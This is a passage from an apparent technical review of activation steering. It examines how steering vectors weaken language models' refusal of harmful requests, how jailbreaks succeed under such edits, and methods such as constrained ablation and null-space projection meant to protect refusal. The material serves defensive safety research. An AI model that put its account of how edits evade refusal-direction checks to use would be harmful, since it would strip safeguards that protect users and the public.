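| Outcome | Share of unsafe answers | Average judge score for refusal strictness |
| Layer edited in Qwen2.5 7B | 19 of 28 | 13 of 28 |

The most likely reasons are the mix of prompts and the refusal score. Ong and colleagues took only 16 of their 96 prompts from the borderline-harmful set, and they averaged the effects over all six sets. A vector that strongly affects refusal of harmful requests might barely change an average that includes coding questions and creative writing. Their refusal score also counts heavy caveats, which a vector that lengthens replies could add without making the model refuse anything. In Qwen2.5 7B, refusal strictness was among the behaviours more closely tied to the general pattern of elaboration.

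The choice of vectors could also matter. Li and colleagues used traits that concern a model's values and its attitude towards users or developers, whereas many of the 67 behaviours are working habits, such as using analogies or citing sources. If few of those vectors overlap much with refusal, a real relationship would be hard to detect. The refusal directions differed too. One came from contrasting harmful with harmless requests, and the other apparently came from prompts written to bring out or suppress strictness. Finally, an edit at layer 13 passes through six more layers than one at layer 19, so the model has more opportunity to transform it.

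None of these explanations has direct support, because Ong and colleagues did not rerun the earlier vectors or prompts. The most informative experiment would be to apply both sets of vectors to Qwen2.5 7B at both layers, test them on the same harmful and borderline requests, and compare each vector with both refusal directions.

For now, a strongly negative cosine between an edit and a well-tested refusal direction is a good reason to expect the edit to weaken refusal. But a cosine near zero is weak evidence that an edit is safe, because the most harmful sparse-autoencoder features in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments had cosines near zero.

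### How later layers can recreate the change

Take the toy vector after removing its overlap, v* = (0, 0.96, 0), and a harmful prompt with activation (5, 0, 12). At α = 8, the edited activation is (5, 7.68, 12), which still scores 5 for refusal. Suppose a later layer adds −0.4 times the second entry to the first. Without the edit, this changes nothing, because the prompt's second entry is zero. With it, the score becomes

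5 − 0.4 × 7.68 = 1.93

The model no longer refuses, even though the edit was perpendicular to r at the layer where it was applied. Later layers can also cancel an overlap with r. If the later layer adds 0.3 times the second entry instead, the original vector's component along r goes from −0.28 to −0.28 + 0.3 × 0.96 ≈ 0.01, and the model still refuses. In both cases, the cosine with r measured at the edited layer would be misleading.

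Ong and colleagues built a forecasting method around this idea. They first collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary replies from each model, without any steering, and recorded the activations at the layer they planned to edit and at another layer four or five layers later. From these they fitted a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. They also trained a linear probe p for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the later activation. The forecast for a steering vector v is

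predicted effect on a behaviour = p · (Wv)

Multiplying v by W estimates what the vector becomes after the layers in between, and the dot product with p estimates how much the result resembles the behaviour. In the toy case, W turns v* into (−0.384, 0.96, 0). With p = (1, 0, 0), the forecast is −0.384 per unit of α, or −3.07 at α = 8, which matches the fall from 5 to 1.93. The forecast for A's effect on B can differ from the forecast for B's effect on A, because the first uses A's vector and B's probe, while the second uses B's vector and A's probe.

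The researchers tested the forecasts on held-out side effects. Among the 10 percent of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 percent of cases in Gemma 3 4B, 78 percent in Gemma 3 12B and 71 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. Always guessing the more common direction was correct in 50 to 58 percent of cases.

Plain cosine came much closer to the forecasting method. In the same test, cosine got 66, 75 and 67 percent of the signs right, and on matching pairs the differences between the two methods were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The forecasting method was better at ranking side effects. For new steering vectors, the average rank correlation between its predictions and the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine. The forecasting method also works for behaviours that have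 a probe but no usable steering vector, where cosine gives no prediction.

These figures cover all kinds of behaviour, and the evidence for safety behaviours is weaker. On four core safety behaviours, the rank correlation was 0.18 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5 7B, though estimates from only four behaviours are noisy. On a wider set of ten, the method did worse than predicting each behaviour's average response to other edits. The forecasts could help developers decide which behaviours to test first, but they can't replace a refusal test.

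The probes seem to be the weak point. Ong and colleagues also ran the edits and applied the probes to the actual change in the later activations, so the result did not depend on W. For new steering vectors, this raised the rank correlation from 0.39 to 0.45 in Gemma 3 12B but slightly lowered it in the other two models. A probe that detects a behaviour in normal text may fail to detect it in activations that an edit has altered.

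### Different vectors, similar pathways

Experiments that follow a vector through the later layers give more direct evidence of how an edit spreads. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effects of vectors that steer refusal itself in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They ran each model on the same text with and without the edit and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. They then kept the edit's effect only in the most important connections and reset the others to their values in the unedited run.

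Between 8 and 11 percent of the connections were enough to recover 85 percent of the edit's effect on the model's next-token choices. In Gemma and Llama, the researchers repeated the analysis with vectors made in three ways, one by difference of means and two by training. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90 percent. Connections identified with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. Randomly chosen sets of connections, even when twice as large, recovered less than 10 percent of the effect.

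Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.10 can therefore act on refusal through nearly the same later components, so low similarity to a known refusal vector does not show that an edit bypasses them. But Cheng and colleagues made all three vectors to control refusal. It is unknown whether a vector for flattery or JSON output uses the same connections, though the same analysis could test this.

The researchers also found how the effect passes through attention. Attention computes scores, which determine how much each token takes from the others, and values, which are the information it takes. When the researchers fixed all the scores at their unedited levels, steering lost only 9 percent of its effect on average. When they fixed the values instead, it lost 64 percent. The edit mostly changes the information that attention passes along and has little influence on which tokens that information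 comes from.

Each attention head applies a fixed matrix to the vector that the edit adds, so a vector pointing in one direction can leave the head pointing in another. Cheng and colleagues translated one of the trained vectors in Gemma into the words it most favoured and found no recognisable connection with refusal. After the vector passed through certain later heads, the associated words included "prohibition" and "safety". A conversion like this could recreate a refusal-related component after someone has removed it. However, the researchers picked these words from longer lists, and this vector, too, was trained on refusals.

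The per-token parts of the layers also matter, since removing the vector's direct input to them reduced the effect by 45 percent. Cheng and colleagues did not analyse these parts in detail. These parts are nonlinear, so a single matrix such as W can only approximate what they do to an edit.

### Edits that leave the usual range

Strong random vectors weaken refusal even though they barely overlap with the refusal direction, so neither overlap nor recreation fully explains their effect. Their size may be the cause instead. A model's activations on ordinary text occupy only part of the available space, and the later layers are trained to process activations from that part. *Why Steering Works* (2026) calls this region the activation manifold and proposes that stronger edits push activations further from it, so later layers process them less reliably. The paper treats this as an assumption and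 applies it to the loss of general ability, so it is not evidence about refusal.

One possible mechanism is the way transformers rescale activations. In the models that Cheng and colleagues analysed, attention first divides each activation by a measure of its size, so a large addition shrinks the activation's other components. The harmful prompt (5, 0, 12) has length 13, and its refusal component is 5/13 = 0.38 of that length. Adding 8v* raises the length to 15.1 and lowers the share to 0.33, while adding 30v* raises the length to 31.6 and lowers the share to 0.16. The share falls even though v* is perpendicular to r and the refusal component is still 5. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether this dilution makes models stop refusing.

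Keeping the activation's length fixed would prevent it from growing, but could cause other damage. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates an edit's effect on an activation's direction from its effect on length. In seven models, probes trained on direction alone recognised concepts almost as well as probes trained on the full activation, while probes trained on length alone did little better than chance. But holding length strictly constant could make the text much less fluent and reduce the model's abilities when an edit changed an activation's direction a lot. Fixing the length wouldn't protect refusal in the toy case either, because rescaling the edited activation to its old length shrinks the refusal component along with the rest.

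General damage to the model does not explain Li and colleagues' results well. MMLU scores usually changed by less than 5 points in their experiments. Llama 2 7B lost up to 8.5 points, but the largest change, in Qwen2.5 7B, was an improvement. Ong and colleagues found side effects throughout their tests even though they limited edits to strengths that kept the text fluent, so an edit does not have to be extreme to change other behaviours.

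### Telling the causes apart

Reversing the sign of an edit is a simple way to distinguish some of these causes. If the damage comes from overlap, or from later layers that convert the vector roughly linearly, an edit that weakens refusal at α should strengthen it at −α. If it comes from the edit's size, both signs should weaken refusal. The rough reversal that Li and colleagues saw therefore suggests that the cause depends on the edit's direction. The random-vector control provides a further check.

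A researcher can separate overlap from recreation by removing the vector's component along the refusal direction and comparing edited and unedited runs at several later layers. If the two runs' activations match along that direction at first but drift apart later, the model is recreating the component. If they never drift apart and refusal still weakens, the edit is probably acting through something outside the estimated direction. An edit can combine these causes, so a clear result at one strength may not hold at another.

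## Removing the refusal-related part of an edit

If part of a steering vector reduces refusal, the obvious remedy is to subtract that part and steer with the rest. The subtraction is one line of arithmetic, but it is hard to choose what to subtract because the standard refusal direction is often the wrong choice.

### Subtracting one direction or several

With a refusal direction r of length 1, subtracting the projection gives the cleaned vector v′ = v − (v·r) r. To remove several directions b₁ to bₖ, subtract one such term for each:

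v′ = v − (v·b₁) b₁ − … − (v·bₖ) bₖ

This formula only works if the directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Take v = (1, 0), b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0.8, 0.6). The formula gives (−0.64, −0.48), which has a component of −0.8 along b₂ instead of zero, because b₁ and b₂ overlap and the formula subtracts the shared part twice. The usual fix is to replace b₂ with its part perpendicular to b₁, rescaled to length 1, before subtracting.

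The subtraction changes only the edit vector, so the model still computes its own refusal component along r from the prompt, and the edit adds nothing to it. Directional ablation applies almost the same formula to the activation, which deletes the refusal signal that the user wants to keep. The phrase "removes the refusal direction" can refer to either operation.

In the toy case from the previous section, with v = (−0.28, 0.96, 0) and α = 8, the cleaned vector v′ = (0, 0.96, 0) leaves the score along r = (1, 0, 0) at 5. Suppose refusal actually depends on the component along w = (0.8, −0.6, 0). The cosine similarity between w and r is 0.8, so r is a fairly good estimate for this field. The original edit shifts the component along w by 8 × (−0.224 − 0.576) = −6.4, and the cleaned edit shifts it by 8 × (−0.576) ≈ −4.6. The subtraction removes only 28 percent of the shift along w, even though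 the cleaned vector would pass a safety check against r.

Later layers make such a mismatch likely. *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on steering several attributes at once, measured the cosine similarity between pairs of attribute vectors at different depths and found that the same pair could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Choosing a single layer to edit therefore changes how two attributes interfere but doesn't avoid the interference.

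If the user knew w, removing it would work much better. Subtracting the component along w from v gives (0.36, 0.48, 0), which has no effect on refusal in this example. But if the second entry carries the wanted trait, the edit loses half its effect on that trait, because the entry falls from 0.96 to 0.48. Removing both r and w to be safe would leave nothing, because v lies in the plane they span.

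### Restoring the length

Subtracting the part of v that lies along the removed direction shortens the vector, so some researchers scale the remainder back up to v's original length. If the cosine similarity between v and the removed direction is c, the remainder has √(1 − c²) times the original length. Rescaling changes little at a cosine of 0.28, but at 0.8 the factor is 0.6, so rescaling multiplies the remainder by 1.67.

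Scaling the cleaned edit back to its original length recovers some efficacy. In the toy case, the vector without w becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0), which keeps 83 percent of the original movement along the second entry. Scaling also rules out the possibility that the cleaned edit is safer only because it is shorter. But it amplifies any harm that the subtraction missed. After removing only r, restoring the length gives (0, 1, 0), which shifts the component along w by −4.8 instead of −4.6, so the edit undoes 25 percent of the original shift instead of 28 percent.

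### Separating false refusal from true refusal

Overlap is hardest to avoid when the edit is meant to change refusal itself. For example, a developer may want a model to stop refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous but keep refusing harmful ones. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) estimated separate directions for true and false refusal. The true-refusal direction r is the usual difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The false-refusal direction f is the difference between prompts that only look harmful and ordinary harmless ones.

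The two directions overlap heavily. In Llama 2 7B, removing f from the activations raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3 to 46.1 percent by phrase matching. Wang and colleagues therefore first take out the part of f that lies along r:

f′ = f − λ (f·r) r

When r has length 1 and λ = 1, f′ is perpendicular to r. Removing the part of the edit along r left compliance with harmful requests at 3.1 percent. The model answered 65.6 percent of the hard OR-Bench prompts with this correction, compared with 100 percent without it and 14.8 percent before any edit.

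Partial orthogonalization sets λ below 1. If f = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and r = (1, 0, 0), then λ = 1 gives (0, 0.8, 0) and λ = 0.5 gives (0.3, 0.8, 0). A lower λ makes the edit stronger but leaves more of the overlap with r in place. The choice of λ matters most for ambiguous requests, such as how to cut off a fish's head, which a cautious model treats as harm to the fish. The right value depends on how the developer wants the model to treat such requests.

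Goyal and Daumé point out that this method, unlike those that add a vector, projects the activations themselves so that they have no component along f′. Because this changes the model's own activations, the edit is safe only if f′ contains nothing that true refusal needs. If the estimate of r is off, as in the toy case, f′ can still contain some of what true refusal needs.

### Perpendicular vectors that still interfere

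The most direct test of whether perpendicular vectors have separate effects is a study of personality steering, *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026). The researchers made one vector for each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in Llama 3 8B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. They then adjusted all five together until every pair was perpendicular to within rounding error. GPT-4o mini scored each trait from 1 to 5 in the models' answers to interview questions, and the researchers took the difference in scores between steering a trait up and steering it down.

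With the original vectors, steering Llama for openness raised its openness score by 3.1 points and lowered its neuroticism score by 3.5. With perpendicular vectors, it raised openness by 2.9 and lowered neuroticism by 3.0. Averaged over the five steered traits, the largest change in any other trait was only 7 percent smaller with perpendicular vectors in Llama and 15 percent smaller in the Mistral model. For agreeableness in Llama, that change was larger with the perpendicular vector.

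Some of this interference may come from the ratings. A reply that sounds open and curious may also sound agreeable and calm, and no choice of vector can separate two traits that a judge infers from the same words. The vectors also combine information from many layers, so two of them can be perpendicular even if the traits overlap at the layer where the edit acts. Bhandari and colleagues did not measure refusal, but their result shows that making an edit's vector perpendicular to a behaviour's vector does not guarantee that the edit leaves that behaviour unchanged.

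They also report that making the vectors perpendicular reduced fluency. For openness, the fluency score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering down. The 5.0 and 3.8 figures come from their earlier paper, so differences between the two experiments could account for part of the drop.

The data used to build the vectors is another obstacle. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends making trait vectors perpendicular before combining them, but acknowledges that this doesn't eliminate interference. In its example of warmth and sycophancy, hardly any of the training examples were warm without being sycophantic, and this remained true after the correction. If a trait vector comes from examples in which the trait nearly always occurs with compliance, the user can't determine from geometry alone what the trait would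 look like without compliance.

Some overlap between concept directions is unavoidable. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) notes that a space of d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap.

### Weighing every change instead of forbidding one

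Projection forbids movement along one direction and ignores all the others. A softer approach puts a price on movement in every direction and looks for the cheapest edit that still works. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, rescale activations to length 1 and fix how closely the edited activation x must align with the target direction. Among all activations of length 1 that meet this requirement, they search for the one with the least damage, which they define as

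damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Here h is the original activation, and Σ is a matrix of average products of activation entries, computed on a sample of ordinary text. The penalty for a shift is larger in directions where ordinary activations are large. For example, if the average squared activation is 9 for the first entry and 1 for the second, and the two are uncorrelated, a shift of 2 has a penalty of 9 × 2² = 36 in the first entry and 1 × 2² = 4 in the second.

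If changes in every direction are penalized equally, the edit with the smallest penalty is a plain rotation of the activation towards the target. Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with this rotation in four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Relative to the rotation, their method changed the steering success rate by between −0.7 and +2.1 percentage points and average accuracy on six general benchmarks by at most 0.33 points. These differences are too small to show that weighting the directions differently helps much. Both methods did far better than adding a vector, so most of the gain seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed.

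They also report a correlation stronger than −0.9 between damage and accuracy in Qwen2.5 14B. But the points come from edits of different strengths, and stronger edits would probably lower accuracy and increase damage under almost any definition of damage.

None of this tests whether the method protects refusal, because the researchers steered the models to comply with harmful requests and counted unsafe answers as success. The default weighting might give refusal little protection, since ordinary text rarely calls for it and the directions involved may get a small penalty. But users can increase the penalty on chosen directions. A large extra penalty on movement along r would make the method avoid that direction. An infinite penalty would rule out such movement entirely, as projection does, and would depend just as much on a good estimate of r.

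### Learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci avoid that dependence by learning the direction from the model's behaviour. Their method, constrained ablation, starts with a finished steering vector v and a random unit vector r̂. At each step, it subtracts the component of v along r̂, rescales the result to v's original length, measures how the model's next-token probabilities change, and adjusts r̂. The model's weights stay fixed. One run takes about 90 minutes on a single data-centre graphics processor for a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model.

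Training r̂ requires a measure of refusal that changes smoothly, which a judge's verdict does not. The measure used is D, a partial KL divergence that sums only over a short list of tokens common in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Suppose the list has one token and the unedited model gives it a probability of 0.9. If the edited model gives it 0.5, D is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.53. If the edited model gives it 0.95, D is about −0.05. D can be negative because the sum leaves out all other tokens, so training rewards making refusal stronger than it was before the edit.

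The method balances three quantities:

| Quantity | Prompts | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Safety loss | 1,844 harmful requests, plain or in one of three jailbreak templates | Refusal tokens in the unedited model and under the cleaned edit, over the first 4 tokens |
| Effect loss | 800 or 900 prompts that bring out the trait | All tokens under the cleaned edit and under the original one, over 16 tokens |
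| False-refusal loss | 1,000 harmless prompts from the hard part of OR-Bench | Refusal tokens under the cleaned edit and in the unedited model |

The method tries to minimise the safety loss while keeping the effect loss below a small tolerance (0.003 or 0.005, depending on the model) and the false-refusal loss at or below zero. The limit on effect loss stops it from protecting refusal by ruining the edit, and the limit on false-refusal loss stops it from making the model refuse everything.

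A standard way to handle such limits is to add them to the objective with adjustable weights:

total = safety loss + λₑ (effect loss − εₑ) + λ_f (false-refusal loss − ε_f)

Here εₑ and ε_f are the two tolerances. Training alternates between two kinds of update, which is why the technique has the name primal-dual. The primal update moves r̂ a small step in the direction that lowers the total and rescales it to length 1. The dual update then adjusts each weight according to whether the limit holds:

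λ ← max(0, λ + η (loss − ε))

For Qwen2.5 7B, the weight on the effect loss, λₑ, starts at 0.4, the step size η is 0.25 and the tolerance is 0.003. If the effect loss is 0.043, λₑ rises to 0.4 + 0.25 × (0.043 − 0.003) = 0.41, and the next primal update gives slightly more weight to preserving the trait. If the loss is below the tolerance, λₑ falls and the safety loss counts for more. Users therefore set tolerances instead of guessing the right weights, although Li and Kasneci did tune the starting weights and step sizes for each model. The procedure may not find the best solution, and it can slightly violate the limits.

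### How well the learned direction works

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness in three models. They measured attack success on JailbreakBench with plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the rates at α = 1, averaged over the traits and the seven conditions, followed by the worst single combination:

| Model | | No edit | Original edit | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
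|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mean | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| | Worst | 43.5% | 63.5% | 61.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Mean | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| | Worst | 20.6% | 59.5% | 35.9% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mean | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| | Worst | 4.7% | 51.2% | 51.4% | 8.3% |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid 13 percent of the average increase in Qwen2.5 7B, 45 percent in the 14B model and 15 percent in Llama. Li and colleagues had obtained similarly weak results from the same subtraction. Removing the learned direction undid 93 percent of the increase in Llama and brought both Qwen models below their unedited rates.

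The improvement carried over to attacks not used in training. Three of the six jailbreaks were automated methods (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR) that search for a working prompt, whereas training had used only fixed templates. With α = 1.5, the original vectors raised AutoDAN's success rate in Qwen2.5 14B by an average of 47.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for the cleaned vectors. The edit was also much stronger than in training, where α was ±0.25 for that model.

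Li and Kasneci state that attack success under the cleaned vectors stayed within 5 points of the unedited rate or fell below it. This is true of averages over the three traits, but not of corrigibility in Llama at α = 1.5, where the cleaned vector raised attack success by 7.1 points on plain requests and by up to 12.5 points with a jailbreak. The original vector had raised these rates by 43.7 and 47.2 points, so cleaning removed most of the increase, but a developer who deployed the cleaned vector would still have a noticeably less safe model.

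The trait mostly survived. GPT-4o scored open-ended replies from 0 to 10, and Li and Kasneci divided the change under the cleaned vector by the change under the original. The average was 105 percent in Qwen2.5 7B, 113 percent in Llama and 88 percent in Qwen2.5 14B, where it dropped to about 75 percent for positive α. A tighter tolerance might have avoided some of that loss. For power-seeking in this model, they tried three values:

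| Effect tolerance | Change in attack success | Change in trait score |
|---|---|---|
| Original edit | +9.85 points | +1.64 |
| 0.001 | −2.74 points | +1.52 |
| 0.005 | −3.36 points | +0.98 |
| 0.01 | −4.00 points | +0.65 |

The tightest setting kept 93 percent of the edit's effect and brought attack success below the unedited model's rate. Loosening it to 0.01 reduced attack success by another 1.3 points but lost more than half of the effect.

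The cleaned vectors hardly changed the rate of false refusals on ordinary Alpaca instructions. On XSTest, they raised it by at most 3.2 points over the unedited model's rate. Scores for general knowledge, mathematics and fact recall mostly stayed within a few points of those under the original edit, though one cleaned vector lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score for following instructions by a further 5.2 points.

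Dropping the limits reveals how much they matter. These are the results for corrigibility in Llama at α = 1, relative to the unedited model:

| Version | Attack success | Trait score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original edit | +18.35 points | +1.68 | −1.80 points |
| Both limits | +1.57 points | +1.75 | −1.80 points |
| No false-refusal limit | +0.21 points | +1.50 | +13.20 points |
| No effect limit | −0.67 points | −1.34 | +9.80 points |
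| Neither limit | −0.70 points | −4.15 | +50.43 points |

Without either limit, false refusals rose by 50 points, and attack success was only 2.3 points lower than with both limits in place.

### How many dimensions to remove

Refusal depends on more than one direction, so removing several might seem safer than removing one. Li and Kasneci learned subspaces of one, two, four and eight dimensions for the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5 7B:

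| Dimensions removed | Attack success | Trait score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.9 points | +1.10 | +0.2 points |
| 1 | −6.8 points | +1.11 | +0.4 points |
| 2 | −8.7 points | +0.49 | +1.0 points |
| 4 | −6.8 points | +0.96 | +0.6 points |
| 8 | −6.0 points | +0.95 | +0.4 points |

Removing two dimensions gave a slightly lower attack success rate but also removed more than half of the trait. For a vector that makes replies shorter, removing one dimension gave the lowest attack success rate and preserved the most of the trait. Li and Kasneci conclude that a single direction captures the harmful part of a vector and that removing a larger subspace also removes useful parts.

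The experiment can't show how many dimensions refusal has, because removing a subspace from one vector always gives the same result as removing a single direction within that subspace. In the floor example, removing the plane of the first two entries from (3, 4, 2) left (0, 0, 2). Removing only the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives the same result, because the part of the vector that lies in the floor, (3, 4, 0), points in that direction. So when a method learns eight dimensions for a single vector, one dimension could have produced the same cleaned vector. The differences in the table must come from how the training search went, or from chance.

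The number of directions removed does matter when they are fixed in advance and the user doesn't know which of them the vector will disturb. Removing each additional direction blocks one more way the vector could affect refusal, but it may also weaken the trait. The number is a poor predictor of how much the trait will weaken. Eight random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain on average only 0.2 percent of a vector's squared length, whereas two well-chosen directions contain all of it in the toy case. It makes more sense to add directions one at a time, starting with those that have the best evidence of affecting refusal, and to measure the trait and both refusal rates after each. There is little reason to include a direction if removing it takes away much of the vector's length without improving refusal.

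### Whether the safety cost is separable from the effect

Li and Kasneci argue that the part of a steering vector that damages safety is largely separable from the part that produces the trait. Their results show that a nearby vector often exists with about the same effect on the trait and far less effect on refusal. This finding is useful, but weaker than the claim that the original vector consists of a harmful part and a useful part.

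The method calls for caution because it can add a push towards refusal as well as remove something harmful. Once the length is restored, removing one suitably chosen direction can turn v into any vector of the same length less than 90 degrees away from it. For instance, removing (−0.96, 0.28, 0) from the toy vector (−0.28, 0.96, 0) gives (0.28, 0.96, 0), which pushes towards refusal exactly as hard as the original pushed against it. The safety loss rewards adding such a push. The run without limits, which ended in widespread refusal, is an extreme case.

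The results for the Qwen models also suggest that cleaning a vector adds something to it. If cleaning only removed the harmful part, attack success should stay near the unedited rate. But in Qwen2.5 7B, the cleaned vectors lowered AutoDAN's success rate in both directions, by 18.5 points at α = 1.5 and by 40.2 points at α = −1.5.

There is independent evidence that different vectors can produce the same trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment in a Llama and a Qwen model. The trait scores changed by only about a tenth of a standard deviation on average. If many vectors produce the same formality, some of them may well leave refusal intact. However, random directions rarely match a direction the model uses, so the result doesn't show that the changes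 needed to protect refusal would be equally harmless to the trait.

Six traits is also a small sample, and only the main three, which Li and Kasneci chose because they were the easiest to steer, have results in more than one model. They tested the other three, sycophancy, a preference for immediate reward, and conciseness, only in Qwen2.5 7B. With the cleaned vectors, attack success fell below the unedited rate for all three. But the original sycophancy vector changed sycophancy by just 0.047 points on the scale, so there was almost no effect to preserve. Conciseness is the most encouraging case because its effect is easy to measure and it has no obvious connection with refusal. The original conciseness vector raised attack success by 8.0 points, while the cleaned one lowered it by 12.3 and shortened replies just as much.

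Each new vector needs its own training run and refusal test because the learned directions don't transfer well enough. Directions for different traits in the same model had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84. Li and Kasneci averaged the three main directions in Qwen2.5 7B and removed the average from the sycophancy vector. The vector then raised attack success by 4.7 points, down from 10.6. When they instead removed a direction learned for that vector, the vector lowered attack success by 5.5 points.

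The refusal-related part of an edit should be hardest to separate from the rest when the wanted behaviour is close to compliance. The edit that Xiong and colleagues built to make models refuse fewer harmless requests is an example, because much of its intended effect is to make responses less likely to open with a refusal. None of Li and Kasneci's traits is that close to refusal, so their success with power-seeking or conciseness is only weak evidence about such cases.

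## Limiting the inputs and layers on which an edit acts

A developer who can't separate a wanted behaviour from compliance can still apply the same steering vector more selectively. An edit that makes a model answer more harmless requests won't weaken its refusal of harmful ones if it never acts on them. Several methods restrict an edit to certain prompts, tokens or layers. Researchers designed most of these methods to add refusal or honesty, so their results are only indirect evidence about how to protect refusal from other edits.

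### Edits that vanish on protected activations

A null-space constraint makes the edit depend on the activation. Instead of adding a fixed vector, the user multiplies the activation h by a matrix E and adds the result:

h′ = h + Eh

The constraint requires Eh to be zero for every activation h in a protected set. To satisfy it, the user finds the subspace spanned by the protected activations and lets E respond only to the part of h perpendicular to it. The perpendicular directions make up the null space.

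Suppose the protected activations come from two harmful prompts, (5, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0). They span the plane of the first two entries, so the edit may depend only on the third entry, h₃. Take the toy vector v = (−0.28, 0.96, 0) from the earlier sections and let Eh = 2h₃v. The edit adds 8v to a harmless prompt's activation at (1, 1, 4) and nothing to the two harmful ones. The vector still points partly against the refusal direction (1, 0, 0), because this constraint limits only which activations the edit changes. Projecting the steering vector would instead restrict the direction of the change.

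A harmful request disguised as fiction has activation (4, 1, 3). It is not in the protected set, so the edit adds 6v to its activation. Its refusal score falls from 4 to 4 − 6 × 0.28 = 2.32, below the toy model's threshold of 3, and the model answers. Adding this prompt to the protected set would eliminate the edit for all inputs, because the three harmful activations span the whole space, and the only matrix that maps all three to zero maps every activation to zero.

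Real models have thousands of dimensions, but the activations of a large protected set span those too. The usual solution is to use directions in which the protected activations are small on average. The user averages the products of every pair of activation entries over the protected set, finds the perpendicular directions (eigenvectors) of the resulting matrix, and treats those along which the protected activations have the smallest mean square as the null space. Including more directions leaves more room for the edit but also increases its effect on the protected prompts.

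Averaging over the protected set can make a rare prompt hard to detect. If 99 protected activations have a third entry of 0 and the disguised prompt has 3, the mean square of that entry is 9/100 = 0.09. The third direction therefore looks nearly empty, and the disguised prompt still receives 6v even though it is in the protected set.

Too small a set causes the opposite problem. If the set contained only (5, 1, 0), the edit could also respond to the direction (−1, 5, 0), and (4, 2, 0) has a sizeable component in that direction. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the constraint to models that take images, notes that too few harmless activations leave the null space under-constrained.

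### AlphaSteer and the untested reverse case

The main test of this constraint for language models, *AlphaSteer* (2025), protects harmless prompts from an edit that adds refusal. It learns a matrix that pushes the activations of harmful prompts towards refusal and produces an edit of approximately zero for harmless ones. Training uses about 14,000 harmless and 2,000 harmful prompts. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, that many harmless activations would normally leave no exact null space, so the method approximates one using a chosen percentage of directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

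In experiments on three models, *AlphaSteer* reports that its method produced more refusals across a range of jailbreaks than earlier steering methods and left general ability largely unchanged. The activations of harmless prompts also changed little as the edit grew stronger, which is the most direct evidence that the constraint works. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) objects that such methods assume a linear edit learned from limited examples will also work on new jailbreaks and unfamiliar harmless prompts.

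Protecting refusal from an edit that targets another trait would require reversing this arrangement, with harmful prompts in the protected set and prompts for that trait outside it. No one appears to have published a test of a null-space constraint used this way. The closest method is Li and Kasneci's constrained ablation, which instead changes the vector and applies the result to every prompt.

The results for AlphaSteer may not carry over to the reverse case, where the prompts to protect are harmful ones. Developers can collect thousands of harmless prompts, and few users try to make a harmless prompt look unusual. People who write jailbreaks do search for unusual prompts, so the protected set would have to cover activations that someone is trying to keep out of it. When AlphaSteer's edit misses a harmful prompt, the model also still has its ordinary refusal, whereas a trait edit that reaches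 an unprotected harmful prompt weakens that refusal.

The protected set must also cover the token positions where the edit acts. An edit that acts on every token of the reply can disturb a refusal after it has begun, even if it leaves the prompt's activations unchanged. The set would therefore need activations from the model's refusals as well as from the harmful requests.

### Switching the edit on by condition

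A simpler approach is an on-off switch. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, compute a second vector c, called the condition vector, which represents a class of prompts. The edit is

h′ = h + f(s) αv, with s = cos(h, proj(h onto c))

Here s is the cosine similarity between the activation and its own projection onto c, and f(s) is 1 if s is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. With h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and s is 0.6. The activation (−3, 4) also scores 0.6, so the score measures how closely an activation lies along the line through c and ignores which way it points. (In practice they first pass the projection through tanh, a function that compresses large values.)

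A class of prompts can score high at one layer and low at another, so the method has to search for the layer, the threshold and whether to steer above or below that threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones at layer 7, and the best rule was to steer when the score s fell below 0.048.

Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a random Alpaca instruction. They averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt, centred them, and took the direction of greatest variation as the condition vector c. Most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat, and most of that time goes to searching for the threshold. The condition's effectiveness soon levelled off as they added examples, so more data may not fix a weak one.

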